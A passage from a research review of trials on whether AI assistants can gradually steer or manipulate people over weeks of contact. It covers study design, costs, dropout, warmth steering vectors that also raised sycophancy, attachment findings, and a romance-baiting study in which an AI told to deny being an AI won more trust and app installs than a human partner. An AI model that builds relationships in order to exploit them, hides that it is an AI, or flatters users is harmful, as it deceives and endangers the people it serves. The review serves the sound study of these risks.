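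People also respond differently to the same AI, so slopes should vary more in the treated group than in the neutral one. If the treated group's slope SD were 0.75 instead of 0.5, each group would need about 1,170 people. A trial with 920 per group would have 70% power instead of the intended 80%.

### What it costs

The pay reported in *Tailored to you* allows a rough budget. Participants earned $20 an hour, and sessions averaged 26 minutes including the questions, so five sessions cost $43.33 per person. The intake survey also took about 26 minutes, which adds $8.67, and everyone who finished received a $4 bonus. The total is $56 each, or about $55,600 for the 992 people in the analysis.

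The team must have paid more than that, because all 1,381 people who completed the intake survey earned money for it, and people who left partway through the week also earned money. Including these payments brings the estimate to between $60,000 and $63,000, not counting Prolific's fees, computing or staff.

Four weeks of weekday sessions at the same rate would cost about $186 per person, or $185,000 for 992 people. The table combines these rates with the power calculation for two groups, assuming the bonus stays at $4 and nobody drops out.

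| Design | People per group | Pay for two groups |
|---|---|---|
| 5 sessions | 35,700 | $4.0 million |
| 10 sessions | 4,700 | $0.93 million |
| 20 sessions | 920 | $0.34 million |
| 20 sessions, opinion asked only after every fifth | 3,200 | $1.2 million |
| 40 sessions | 460 | $0.33 million |

Following fewer people for longer is a much cheaper way to detect slow steering. Beyond twenty sessions, though, the extra saving is very small, because more sessions don't reduce the differences between people's slopes. Asking the target question after every session takes a few seconds and cuts the required sample by more than two thirds.

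Shorter sessions also save money, but they give the AI less time to influence people. At the £12 an hour that Kirk and colleagues paid, twenty ten-minute conversations cost £40 per person, plus pay for the time spent on questionnaires and bonuses for completing weeks.

### People who leave

Some participants always drop out, and they may differ from those who stay. Suppose a pushy AI would move 300 out of 1,000 people by 10 points and leave the other 700 unmoved, for an average of 3 points. If 400 of the unmoved people get tired of it and quit, the average among those who remain is 5. If instead 200 of the people it would have moved become suspicious and quit, the average is 1.25. Analyzing only the people who finish can overstate or understate the effect.

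Equal dropout rates do not remove the problem. The neutral group might also lose 400 people, but to boredom, which could affect everyone alike. The two groups would then no longer be comparable.

In *Tailored to you*, just under 10% of those who completed the first session did not finish the week. Dropout did not differ significantly between the groups, and the team analysed only the people who finished. Kirk and colleagues kept 91% of the people who had at least one session and also found no difference in dropout between groups. With losses this small, the bias from dropout is probably modest. If the 90% who stayed had moved by an average of 5 points and the 10% who left had not moved at all, the true average would be 4.5 points.

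The best remedy for dropout is to keep surveying people who have stopped talking to the AI, and to analyse everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to. Quitting the chatbot then counts as a result, which is appropriate because most people would escape a manipulative product by leaving it. This works only if they keep answering the surveys. When they don't, the growth model can use the answers they gave before they left, and Zhao and Edland adapt their formula to allow for dropout. This method assumes that the recorded data account for why people left, which is false if someone quits because of something the AI said after her last survey.

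Kirk and colleagues also checked their results with inverse probability weighting. If half of the participants over 60 leave, for example, each one who stays counts twice. Weighting corrects for age, loneliness or anything else in the baseline survey, but not for a trait that nobody measured, such as skill at noticing sales tactics.

### Paid to talk, and watched while talking

Participants in these trials would lose a bonus if they missed a session, so they had a reason to come back even if they found the assistant tiresome, whereas ordinary users would close the app. A trial with paid sessions therefore measures what happens when people keep talking, which may overstate the AI's effect on the public. It may also understate the effect on heavy users, because a lonely person who would have talked for three hours has to stop after twenty minutes.

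Researchers could pay people for answering surveys and let them talk to the AI as much as they like. That would be closer to real use, but time spent with the AI would no longer be randomly assigned, and people who chose to talk more might be more persuadable to begin with. The fair comparison would then be between everyone offered one AI and everyone offered the other, but the result would combine how attractive each AI is with how much it influences the people who use it.

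Mitchell and colleagues point out that people who know researchers are logging their conversations may behave differently from people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They may confide less, for example, which would leave the AI with less to use to manipulate them. The people willing to join such a study are also not a random sample of the public.

Being watched also affects the neutral comparison group, so part of the distortion cancels out when researchers subtract one group's results from the other's. Wariness that matters only when the AI is trying to influence people doesn't cancel out. If people resist a sales pitch more when observed than they would at home, the trial will underestimate manipulation, and researchers can't detect this from the comparison group.

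Asking the same question every day creates a similar problem. After two weeks of rating the same policy, a participant may guess what the study is about, or repeat her previous answer to look consistent. Hiding the question among others helps. A stronger check is to randomly assign some participants to answer it only at the beginning and end. If their final opinions match those of people who answered daily, the daily questioning probably did little harm. Each extra group adds to the cost of the trial.

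### Models that retire before the results appear

Kirk and colleagues built and tested the steering vector, ran their trials between April and June 2025, and published later that year. A four-week trial can take most of a year from design to publication, and by then the developer may have replaced or withdrawn the model. Companies also update models without changing their names, which could alter the treatment during a trial.

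Researchers can solve the problem of access by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and keep. Kirk and colleagues used one, Llama-3.1-70B, because they needed to alter its internal activity. They acknowledge that it is far smaller than the leading systems, and a small effect from a weak model is little evidence about the effect of a stronger one. A developer could instead give researchers a fixed copy of an unreleased model, but it would have to either delay the release or get the results after it.

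A more promising approach is to measure the effect of a behaviour and then check how strongly newer models show it. Kirk and colleagues had another language model score 100 AI systems, released between 2023 and 2025, on how strongly they sought a relationship with the user. On the trial's scale, where 0 was the unaltered Llama and 1 the warmest version, the median model released in 2025 scored 0.28. Researchers could score next year's models in an afternoon and use the trial's results to estimate their effect. The estimate covers only warmth, though, and a newer model with the same score might be much better at arguing.

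## What repeated-contact trials have found about relationships with AI

Most of the repeated-contact trials described so far study whether weeks of conversation with an AI lead people to grow attached to it, confide in it or become lonelier. If building a relationship works as a route to manipulation, it has to begin with changes like these.

Kirk and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, ran the largest of these trials. Other researchers have used commercial products. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had people spend ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with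 Replika, a companion app, or playing word games such as Wordle.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, August 2026) reports three short studies and further outcomes from the 28-day trial that Fang and colleagues analysed. Both papers cover 981 people in the same nine groups, which combine three kinds of topic with three ways of talking to ChatGPT, and Shi and colleagues refer readers to Fang and colleagues for the other outcomes.

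| Trial | People | Contact | What the researchers varied | Group without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 enrolled | Weekdays for four weeks | Warmth, topic, memory | No, but 1,506 others had one session |
| Fang and colleagues; Shi and colleagues | 981 analysed | Daily for 28 days | Text or voice, topic | No |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 enrolled | Daily for 21 days | Companion app or word games | Yes |
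| Trial of flattering AI | 1,400 assigned | 12 sessions in three weeks | Flattering, challenging or neutral AI | Yes |
| *Tailored to you* | 992 analysed | Five days | What the AI knew about the person | No |

### A dial for warmth

The steering vector that Kirk and colleagues used deserves a closer look, because their results depend on what it changed. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and at each layer it represents every word, or piece of a word, as a list of thousands of numbers. A steering vector is another list of the same length. Researchers add it to the model's own numbers at one layer, which alters everything the later layers compute:

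new activity = original activity + λ × vector

The multiplier λ sets how much of the vector the researchers add. At 0 the model behaves as its developer released it, at 1 they add one full copy, and at −1 they subtract one.

To find a vector for warmth, the team had three language models write thousands of test cases, each with a relationship-seeking reply and a relationship-avoiding one. In a relationship-seeking reply, the model might joke, claim to have feelings or a past, share something personal, or show interest in where the friendship is going. Training changed only the vector, until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and the relationship-avoiding ones less likely, and subtracting it did the reverse. The team trained 32 vectors at various layers of two models and kept the one that best combined control over warmth with coherent replies, at layer 31 of Llama-3.1-70B.

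The trial used five doses: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. In a separate check with 297 people, ratings of warmth rose linearly with the dose, and the replies stayed coherent. One unit of λ raised an automated warmth score by 2.39 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.78 and 1.83 points for equivalent steps in written instructions to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, respectively.

The vector also affected sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The model's score on a sycophancy test rose from 36.9% at a dose of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5. The trial used a narrower range of doses, but people with a warm AI probably also had one that agreed with them more, and the trial can't separate the effects of warmth and agreement.

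The paper's main comparison is between the two warm doses and the two cold ones, and it leaves out the unaltered model. A six-point gap between warm and cold may therefore overstate the effect of making an ordinary assistant warmer.

### Liking and wanting

After the first session, people rated the warm AIs 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on the 0 to 100 scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had fallen to 4 points.

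Part of this narrowing is habituation, in which people respond less to something pleasant as they get used to it. Ratings of the warm AIs fell by 0.17 points a session, while ratings of the cold AIs rose by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the narrowing came from people coming to like an assistant that had seemed dull at first. People liked the AI most at a warmth dose of 0.5 and rated it lower at 1, possibly because its displays of emotion and claims of lived experience put them off.

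Researchers who study addiction distinguish liking, the pleasure someone gets from a thing, from wanting, the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but a gambler can keep wanting to bet long after he stops enjoying it. Kirk and colleagues looked for the same split. Their main measure of wanting was the Friday question about sadness.

People with a warm AI were on average 6.0 points sadder than people with a cold one. Over the month, sadness rose by 1.9 points a week across all groups, while people's ratings of feeling connected to the AI and understood by it fell by 1.7 points a week. Both changes were faster with warmer AIs. Early excitement also fades in human friendships, but mutual understanding normally deepens.

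The rise in sadness came mainly from the final week, when participants were about to lose the AI for good. People who use companion apps don't face a set end date, so the end of the experiment may have produced some of the measured sadness. Attachment may also have been building all along, with people noticing it only when they were about to lose the AI. A future trial could test these explanations by telling half of the participants that they may keep the assistant.

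The team also estimated each person's own trend, because averages can hide people who react differently. Liking for the AI and sadness at the end of the week both rose for 45% of people and both fell for 18%. Another 14% liked the AI more without growing sadder. The remaining 23% grew sadder while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign of dependency.

They estimate that for every 23 people given a warm AI instead of a cold one, one more person falls into this last group. The figure is one in 11 when people who discussed emotional matters with a warm AI are compared with people who discussed politics with a cold one. "Dependency" is a strong word here, because people are sorted only by whether each trend points up or down. Someone whose ratings barely moved can land in the same group as someone who can't give up the AI.

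People's behaviour at the end is stronger evidence than what they said. When offered the choice of saying goodbye to the AI or finishing at once, 44% said goodbye, and they had reported much more sadness than the others (65.6 points against 35.9). The odds of saying goodbye were half as high in the group that had only one session, or about 28% of people. Some of this is ordinary politeness towards machines. The warm AIs as a whole did not get significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones, because people also often said goodbye to the coldest AI. Of those who did, 15.8% felt worse about it afterwards.

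### One session compared with a month

Kirk and colleagues can show what researchers would have concluded about the same treatment from a single session. Each number in the table is the difference between warm and cold AIs on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | One session | Four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI is | 11 | 4 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 1.3 (not significant) | 5.8 |
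| Belief that AI is really conscious | 0.9 (not significant) | 4.9 |

The first row compares the first and twentieth sessions of the month-long trial. The other two compare the month-long trial with the single-session trial. After a month, people's preference for a warm AI was much weaker than after one conversation, and the AI had effects on them that were not apparent after one conversation.

People who had one conversation answered the questions about companionship and consciousness a month later, while people who had twenty answered on the last day. The larger effects could come from more contact or from more recent contact. Surveying the twenty-conversation group again after a month without the AI would separate these explanations and show whether their attachment lasts.

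People with a warm AI saw it as more of a friend and less of a tool, by 14.5 points, one of the largest differences in the trial. The gap was present by the end of the first week and did not change significantly afterwards.

### No gain in wellbeing

People's mood after a conversation was 2.5 points higher with a warm AI than with a cold one, though this benefit shrank as the sessions went on. Warmth had no clear effect on broader wellbeing after four weeks. The difference between the groups was 0.00 standard deviations (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) on a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, and 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10) on a measure of loneliness and social ties. These intervals rule out all but a very small effect on either measure over that period in the general population.

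The topic of conversation mattered slightly more. People who discussed emotional and personal topics ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations below that of people who discussed politics. But compared with people in a separate trial who had only one session, the emotional group was no worse and the political group was better. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations with an AI may take the place of something more useful without doing direct harm. This interpretation relies on comparing the two trials, and they did not randomly assign people between them.

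Guingrich and Graziano also found no effect on loneliness or social health, and their trial had the advantage of a group that used no chatbot. But their null result is much weaker evidence, because only 155 people completed the trial, too few to reliably detect differences smaller than about 0.45 standard deviations. They had also asked participants not to tell Replika anything sensitive, a sensible precaution that may have kept the relationships shallow.

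People chatting with Replika did report a stronger wish for company and support than people playing word games after one week and after two, at about 1.95 against 1.5 on a five-point scale. The difference was gone by day 21. The trial compared several outcomes on several survey dates, so an isolated result like this could be due to chance.

Within the Replika group, people who attributed more human qualities to the chatbot also reported that it had affected their relationships more, mostly for the better. The data fit a statistical model in which people who want company see the chatbot as more human and so feel its effects more, but Guingrich and Graziano did not randomise how human people found it. Players who attributed more of a mind to their word games also reported larger effects on their social lives, so part of the pattern probably reflects a tendency to give high answers to every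 question. Scores on the separate social health questionnaire were not associated with how human people found the chatbot.

In Fang and colleagues' trial, people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, saw other people less and scored higher on emotional dependence. The researchers describe these links as correlations. The trial set a minimum of only five minutes a day and people chose how much longer to talk, so lonely people may have talked more. Daily averages ranged from one minute to nearly 28.

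The trial randomly assigned people to type, talk to a neutral voice or talk to an expressive one. Among people who used the chatbot for the same amount of time, those in the voice groups were slightly less lonely and less dependent on it than those who typed. But the assignment also affected how long people used it, from an average of 4.4 minutes a day by text to 6.2 with the expressive voice. Someone who types for six minutes a day is an unusually keen user, while someone who talks to the expressive voice for that long is typical. Comparing people with equal times therefore means comparing different kinds of people, and random assignment no longer guards against that.

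The trial took its starting measure of dependence after a week of use, so the analysis misses any growth during that week. The analysis also covered only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled (39%), whereas about nine in ten of the people who started Kirk and colleagues' trial finished it. Shi and colleagues list the reasons for exclusion, which include missed daily tasks and too few messages. A trial that drops people who lose interest in the chatbot will tend to find more attachment than the public would show.

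### Turning to AI instead of people

The trials agree more on a narrower outcome, whom people would choose to talk to. Shi and colleagues asked participants in the ChatGPT trial, before and after the 28 days, whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI and whether they would with a human. The share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%.

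The shift depended on the topic. The share choosing AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2% among people assigned personal topics and from 24.9% to 34.4% among those who chose their own. It stayed at about 20% among those assigned impersonal topics, such as how historical events shaped technology. Because the researchers randomised topics, this comparison is better evidence than the overall rise, which could have had other causes in a trial where everyone used AI.

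Although the groups were formed at random, 31.6% of the personal group favoured AI at the start, compared with 20.2% of the impersonal group. If the groups were of similar size, chance would very rarely produce a gap that wide. The exclusions may have removed different kinds of people from each group. Shi and colleagues adjust for people's first answers, which helps, but the groups could still differ in other ways.

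Such a change can begin within minutes. In two short studies, Shi and colleagues randomly assigned people to discuss an emotional experience for five minutes with an AI or with another participant. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. Kirk and colleagues found no effect of one warm conversation on people's intentions a month later. Perhaps the shift fades after one conversation and daily contact renews it, but nobody has tested that in a single study.

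*Tailored to you* found that after five days of asking an AI for relationship advice, people in two of the three groups became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. The third group, whose chatbot drew on an intake survey, did not. The researchers suggest that a chatbot reciting facts from a questionnaire feels more like a machine, and so competes less with human advisers. Participants in the three-week trial of flattering AI also came to find contact with other people more effortful and less satisfying.

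This result bears on manipulation more directly than loneliness scores do. The woman in the savings example is safer if she mentions the fund to her sister before she transfers the money. An assistant that gradually became the only one she asked would remove that protection, even if it did so unintentionally. So far, the evidence is what people say they would do. Shi and colleagues note that they did not track whom participants turned to in daily life.

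### Repetition mattered more than memory

*Tailored to you*, a DeepMind study, compared the memory and survey chatbots with one that knew nothing about the person, to test whether personalisation helps an AI build a relationship. People's closeness to the chatbot rose by 0.15 points a session, or about 0.6 over the week, at the same rate in all three groups. So did their ratings of how deep and intimate the conversations were. People also became more willing to act on the advice, and the group with survey profiles, which started out warier, caught up over the week.

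Everyone in the trial used AI, so some of these increases could come from people getting used to the questions or from spending five days thinking about relationships. The finding about memory is firmer, because the team randomly assigned it and Kirk and colleagues found much the same over four weeks. Participants in Kirk's study could tell whether the AI remembered them, scoring its memory at 83.6 out of 100 with the feature on and 33.0 with it off. Yet memory had no effect on how much they liked the AI and little effect on most other outcomes. People also rated warm AIs without memory 13 points more personalised than cold ones, so warmth apparently gives some of the impression of being known.

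Memory may still affect what people reveal. The DeepMind team counted personal disclosures in the transcripts and found that the number per conversation rose in every group, but faster with the chatbot that had memory (by about 0.25 a session, against 0.16 without personalisation). People's own reports showed no such difference. The team had not planned this comparison as a main test and did not correct for the many others it ran, so the result needs repeating. If it holds, studies that rely only on self-reports will underestimate how much people tell the AI.

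The two trials seem to conflict on closeness, which rose over five days in DeepMind's trial and fell over four weeks in Kirk and colleagues' trial. The timing of the questions may explain the difference. Kirk and colleagues first asked how connected people felt on the Friday of the first week, after five conversations. If closeness climbs for several days and then slowly declines, they started measuring after the climb, and DeepMind's trial ended before the decline. This is a guess, because the trials also used different models, topics and wording. Asking people how close they feel every day for a month would test it.

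### Did any AI use the attachment?

In the savings example, the manipulation depends on the request that follows three weeks of kindness. In the results reported by Kirk, Fang, the DeepMind team, and Guingrich and Graziano, no AI made a request that drew on the relationship, and none of the chatbots had a hidden goal of that kind. A few parts of the trials come close.

Kirk and colleagues have left their influence tasks for a separate paper. These include the charity decisions and a weekly discussion of whether people would continue with the study. Someone attached to the AI might agree to continue for its sake. If warm and cold AIs were equally successful in the first week and the warm ones did better by the fourth, that would be good evidence that a relationship can raise compliance.

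The DeepMind team's paperclip task tested reliance on the fifth day. Neither personalised group copied more of the impossible suggestions than the control group. The group with memory may have copied more of the sensible ones, but this comparison was also unplanned. Nobody did the task on the first day, so we can't tell from this trial whether five days of growing closeness made people more compliant.

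The Replika app advertises its paid subscription to users, but subscribing was not among Guingrich and Graziano's five main outcomes. The goodbye task in Kirk and colleagues' trial measured what people would do for an AI they were about to lose, but the researchers offered the choice, and the AI did not ask anyone to stay.

These trials can detect attachment, reliance and disclosure, but none of the three is a measure of an AI's ability to manipulate people. Suppose that 5% of people would move their savings at the suggestion of a neutral assistant. An assistant that people miss more, by six points on a sadness scale, might get 6% to do it, or 20%, because nobody has measured how attachment affects compliance. The effect may also depend on the request. People saw the warm AI as much more of a friend than the cold one, but rated it no more helpful (a difference of 0.2 points), so friendship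 might make them much more likely to respond to a plea for company but no more likely to follow a tip about a fund.

Reliance is an ambiguous sign of manipulation because Kirk and colleagues counted people who had used the AI's information or acted on its advice, and the advice may have been good. The warm AI scored only 2.7 points higher on this measure. Disclosure gives a manipulator information to use, but people confided in every version of the AI. Their comfort with sharing personal thoughts averaged 68 out of 100 across the trial, and warmth raised it by 2.5 points.

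A trial that finds no change in wellbeing is also only weak evidence that the AI can't manipulate people. A person can give her usual answers about loneliness and anxiety a week before losing her savings to an assistant.

A direct test would end a repeated-contact trial with a request to each participant, randomly choosing whether it comes from the assistant they know or from an unfamiliar one using the same words.

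## Trials in which the AI tries to change what people believe or do over days and weeks

In few studies does an AI pursue a goal over repeated sessions with the same person. Two come close. In one, an AI befriended people for a week and then asked them to install an app. In the other, people discussed one topic with an AI once a week for four weeks. Neither had a comparison group that could show whether repetition made the AI more influential.

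### A week with two partners

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, simulated the trust-building stage of pig-butchering scams, which they call romance-baiting because they consider the more common name dehumanising. They recruited 36 volunteers from the first author's university and its networks. Four took part in a pilot and 32 began the main study. Ten of the 32 dropped out, which the team attributed to lack of time or interest, so the results cover 22 people.

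Each participant exchanged text messages with two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. They had agreed to a study of how people form relationships online, and believed that both partners were human. One was a university employee with six hours of training. The other was a software agent running on two language models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, with instructions to deny being an AI. The partners had similar invented biographies and the same general plan for building a friendship, and the team ruled out romance.

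In an exit survey, participants rated their trust in each partner on five-point scales, for example on whether they could confide in that partner. The team took the questions from published questionnaires on trust between two people, trust in online conversations and the feeling of connection, and averaged the answers into one score. Because everyone rated both partners, someone who trusts everybody would raise both scores without changing the difference between them. The AI's average was higher, and a gap that large would arise by chance in fewer than 1% of such studies if people trusted both partners equally (p = 0.007). The difference was clearest on emotional trust and connection. On reliability and online trust, it could more easily have been due to chance (p = 0.076 and 0.085).

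On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI succeeded with 46% of participants and the human partner with 18%.

### How little 22 people can establish

Among 22 people, these percentages amount to about ten installations for the AI and four for the human. The 95% intervals for those counts are 27% to 65% for the AI and 7% to 39% for the human.

Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant but do not report a test of it. Only people who installed exactly one of the two apps provide evidence of a difference between the partners, so its significance depends on how many installed both. If all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, then six installed only the AI's app and nobody installed only the human's. A split that uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time. With any smaller overlap, the probability is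 above the usual 5% threshold, and it reaches 18% if nobody installed both.

The two requests also differed, with the human recommending a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app, each with its own story. Some people may just have wanted a productivity app more. Swapping the apps for half of the participants would have removed this problem. People also gave the AI more of their attention, sending it between 70% and 80% of their messages. The human partners were amateurs doing this as part of their regular jobs, and the team expects that real fraudsters would do better.

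The main difficulty in measuring the effect of relationship-building is that both partners had a week, so the trial has no comparison with a request made on the first day. If 40% of people would install an app for a stranger, the friendship with the AI made almost no difference, but if only 5% would, it made a large one.

The first-day rate might well have been high. Partners introduced themselves as part of the study team, and the AI mentioned on the last day that the study was ending, so participants could reasonably have taken the app for one more task. Participants were also asked not to tell anyone about the study until it was over for everyone, which ruled out asking a friend whether to install the app. The survey measured trust only once, at the end, so it can't show whether trust grew during the week.

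It is also unclear how many participants were deceived. When they learned that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, because nearly everyone who had voiced doubts during the week had decided that the partner was human. But some participants may have had suspicions they didn't mention and complied anyway. That would make the study a weaker simulation of fraud, but more relevant to ordinary assistants, whose users know they are talking to software.

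### Four weeks of argument

*Talk2AI* studied many more people for longer, but gave the AI a much weaker goal. In spring 2025, Italian adults had four conversations, a week apart, with GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 or a model from the French company Mistral. Each person kept the same model and topic throughout, and the topic was climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation. Of the 2,644 people who registered, 814 finished all four weeks and 770 remained after quality checks, so the results describe only 29% of those who registered.

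The team hid an instruction in the first message asking the model to point out fallacies in the person's arguments. Later instructions asked for replies of about 100 words and told the model never to let the user change the subject. The team did not tell the models to persuade anyone or give them a position to defend, so the same model might criticise a climate sceptic and then an activist. Participants also received suggested replies that encouraged them to question the AI. The study did not include a group without AI or a group whose AI talked about something else.

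After each session, people rated from 1 to 100 how convinced they still were of their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their opinion. Neither rating shows what the opinion was or which way it moved. In a sample record the team published, a participant gave 100 for conviction and 50 for opinion change after the same conversation. The participant's written comment defines climate change and lists its causes, but doesn't indicate what the participant had reconsidered.

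Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, later analysed how the ratings changed over the four weeks. They divided the scale into five bands and compared people's moves between bands with those expected if everyone's later ratings were shuffled. People stayed in the same band more often than chance predicts, and those who moved mostly went to a neighbouring one. People who started out highly convinced seldom became much less convinced. Reported opinion change varied more than conviction did.

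These results are weak evidence against gradual steering. The three middle bands are each 20 to 30 points wide, so an AI that moved someone by two points a week would usually leave them in the same band. The bands show how people's ratings moved, but not whether the average person reported more influence with each week. More basically, the models weren't steering people towards anything, so there was no reason for small shifts to add up.

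Carrillo and colleagues also looked at which kinds of people reported the most influence, this time using the exact ratings. Trust in language models was the strongest predictor. Measured traits and features of the conversations explained 17% of the variation in reported opinion change, and adding a separate starting level for each person raised this to 55%. People evidently differ in some lasting way, but the difference could be in how easily an AI influences them or in how they use a rating scale. People who like chatbots may also be quicker to credit them with changing their minds. The paper's title, which says that models can persuade *only* susceptible people, goes well beyond this evidence.

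One of the four models is a Mistral model, which the dataset paper identifies as Mistral Large but the later analysis identifies as Mistral 8b, a much smaller model.

### Trials with a goal or repetition, but not both

Several recent experiments follow participants over time but have them interact with the AI only once. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), participants judged a set of moral dilemmas alone, later discussed 20 dilemmas with a model programmed with a moral stance, and later still judged them alone again. Because only one of the three waves involves the AI, the study can measure how much of the effect of one discussion lasts, but not what a second would add.

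In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), participants discussed possible misinformation with an AI in three sessions, two weeks apart. Their measured rate of agreement with the AI rose from 20.9% to 28.5%, while their rate of independent thinking stayed at about 7%. The AI was openly trying to help them, but growing agreement would also be useful to an AI with a hidden goal. The rise does not necessarily mean that people were deferring more. The AI's own rate of independent thinking rose from 16.9% to 24.8%, so people may have agreed more because its arguments improved.

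The most relevant result comes from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), in which human and AI persuaders tried to win people's agreement over a series of trials, sometimes by arguing for false claims. A record of being helpful raised the AI's success rate from 74% to 90%, but raised the human persuaders' rate only from 50% to 51%. AI persuaders with a mixed record succeeded only 55% of the time.

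The increase from 74% to 90% is only just significant (p = 0.041). If it holds up, it suggests that an AI can gain influence by being useful first, without any friendship. Another result in the study is consistent with people starting with high trust and losing it when the help turns out to be bad. If so, a manipulative assistant might only need to avoid obvious mistakes until it makes its request.

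### A relationship phase, then a request

In the test suggested earlier, either a familiar AI or a stranger makes the same harmless request. Adding two groups turns this into a full trial with a relationship phase and a request phase. Researchers randomly assign each participant to one of the four groups.

| Group | First three weeks | Who makes the request |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | Daily talks with an AI that builds a relationship | The same AI |
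| Neutral | Daily talks with a civil AI that does not | The same AI |
| Warm, then a stranger | Daily talks with an AI that builds a relationship | An unfamiliar AI |
| Cold | A few short surveys | An unfamiliar AI |

Suppose that 30% agree in the warm group, 22% in the neutral group, 20% in the group that meets a stranger and 15% in the cold group. Three weeks with the warm AI then raised agreement by 15 points compared with no contact. Eight of those points came from warmth, because the neutral group spent the same time with its AI. Ten of the 15 points depended on the request coming from the AI people knew, because 20% agreed when a stranger asked. The other five would have appeared with any chatbot, perhaps because people had grown used to chatbots or come to trust the researchers. Such trust may explain part of Gressel and colleagues' 46%.

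The cold group should get its request on the same day as the others. If it got the request on day 1, its rate would include people who would have dropped out by day 22, so the two rates would come from different kinds of people. Recruiting the cold group separately from the same pool, as Kirk and colleagues did for their single-session trial, would also leave it unclear whether the groups were comparable.

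Wording the request the same way for everyone makes the groups comparable but may understate what the AI can do. If a participant has mentioned that she is worried about her sister's rent, the AI could build its request around that. To measure how much tailoring adds, researchers could let the AI write its own request, within limits they set, for a randomly chosen half of each group.

Raters find it hard to judge consistently from transcripts whether an AI manipulated someone, but they agree more often about how far it pursued a goal. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, two trained raters scored 17 conversations for manipulation on a five-point scale and gave the same score to only 35% of them. They agreed on 76% when scoring how far the AI had pursued its hidden incentive.

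The number of people needed in each group depends on the rates of agreement in the two groups under comparison, p1 and p2:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

The 1.96 and 0.84 mean the same as in the formula for the growth model.

| Agree to a cold request | Agree after the relationship | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | 46% | 40 |
| 5% | 20% | 73 |
| 18% | 25% | 540 |
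| 5% | 6% | 8,100 |

The first row uses the rates from the romance-baiting study. Detecting even an effect that large would take about twice as many people in each group as that study had in total, although asking everyone twice, as that study did, gives more information per participant.

Extra sessions do not reduce these group sizes, because each person answers the request only once. At the rates the DeepMind team paid, four weeks of contact would cost about $100,000 for a group of 540 and $1.5 million for a group of 8,100. The cold group costs far less per person, so researchers can make it larger and the other groups somewhat smaller.

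### What researchers may do to participants

An ethics board approved the deception in the romance-baiting study for four reasons. The board judged that the risk was no greater than in everyday online messaging, where people can't be sure who they are talking to. It also judged that telling participants beforehand would have invalidated the study, and that no design without deception could have answered the question. Finally, participants would be debriefed immediately and could have their data deleted.

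The claim about everyday risk is the hardest to accept, because people who join a university study expect the university to protect them from the lies that strangers tell online.

Trials of ordinary assistants can use less deception. Participants in *Talk2AI* knew from the consent form that they would be talking to an AI, so a similar trial of manipulation would have to hide only the AI's goal. Researchers could also warn everyone that the assistant may try to influence them on some subject during the month, without naming the subject. The warning might put people on guard, but researchers could measure how much in a cheap single-session experiment that warns half of the participants.

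Excluding vulnerable people protects them but limits what a trial can show. Gressel and colleagues screened volunteers for severe distress, excluded anyone under 18 and recruited mainly from a university, where people are probably more used to digital technology than typical fraud victims. These precautions are sensible, but they leave out many of the people who would be easiest for an AI to manipulate. A trial without the loneliest people can't show that they are safe from manipulation. Researchers can check whether compliance rises with loneliness among participants, but it might rise more steeply among lonelier people who were left out.

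Stopping rules limit harm during the trial. In the romance-baiting study, software searched the messages for signs of anxiety, harassment or self-harm, and a research assistant read the chats twice a day. After a moderate warning, the team would have paused both conversations, phoned the participant the same day and offered to let them withdraw. After a severe one, it would have ended the participant's involvement and referred them for counselling. The team reports no warnings of either kind.

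A trial of gradual steering needs a stopping rule that doesn't depend on distress, because a person whose opinion is slowly moving shows none. Researchers could stop the steering for anyone who has moved by 20 points, but that would also cut off the largest effects and make the AI look weaker than it is. To avoid this, they can decide in advance to count reaching 20 points as an outcome, and compare how many people in each group get there.

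Some effects may outlast the study. In the moral-judgment study by Teng and colleagues, the shift in participants' judgments lasted two weeks. Participants did not notice the chatbot was trying to influence them, and they liked it as much as the neutral one. Participants who become attached to the AI can also feel a loss when the study ends, which is partly why the romance-baiting team kept its study to seven days. Even so, one participant said after the reveal, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real."

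Debriefing is supposed to undo the deception. Gressel and colleagues told people that one of their partners had been an AI, asked them to guess which, and then named it. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) describes a fuller debriefing. After people had chatted for a month with a companion that followed programmed conversational strategies, researchers interviewed them in stages, each revealing more about how the system worked. In a manipulation trial, researchers could go through each participant's transcript with them and point out where the AI had pushed, though the staff time would be expensive in a trial with thousands of people. Researchers could check whether the debriefing had worked by asking about the targeted belief again a month later, and then give more help to those who still held it.

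### From a harmless request to a harmful one

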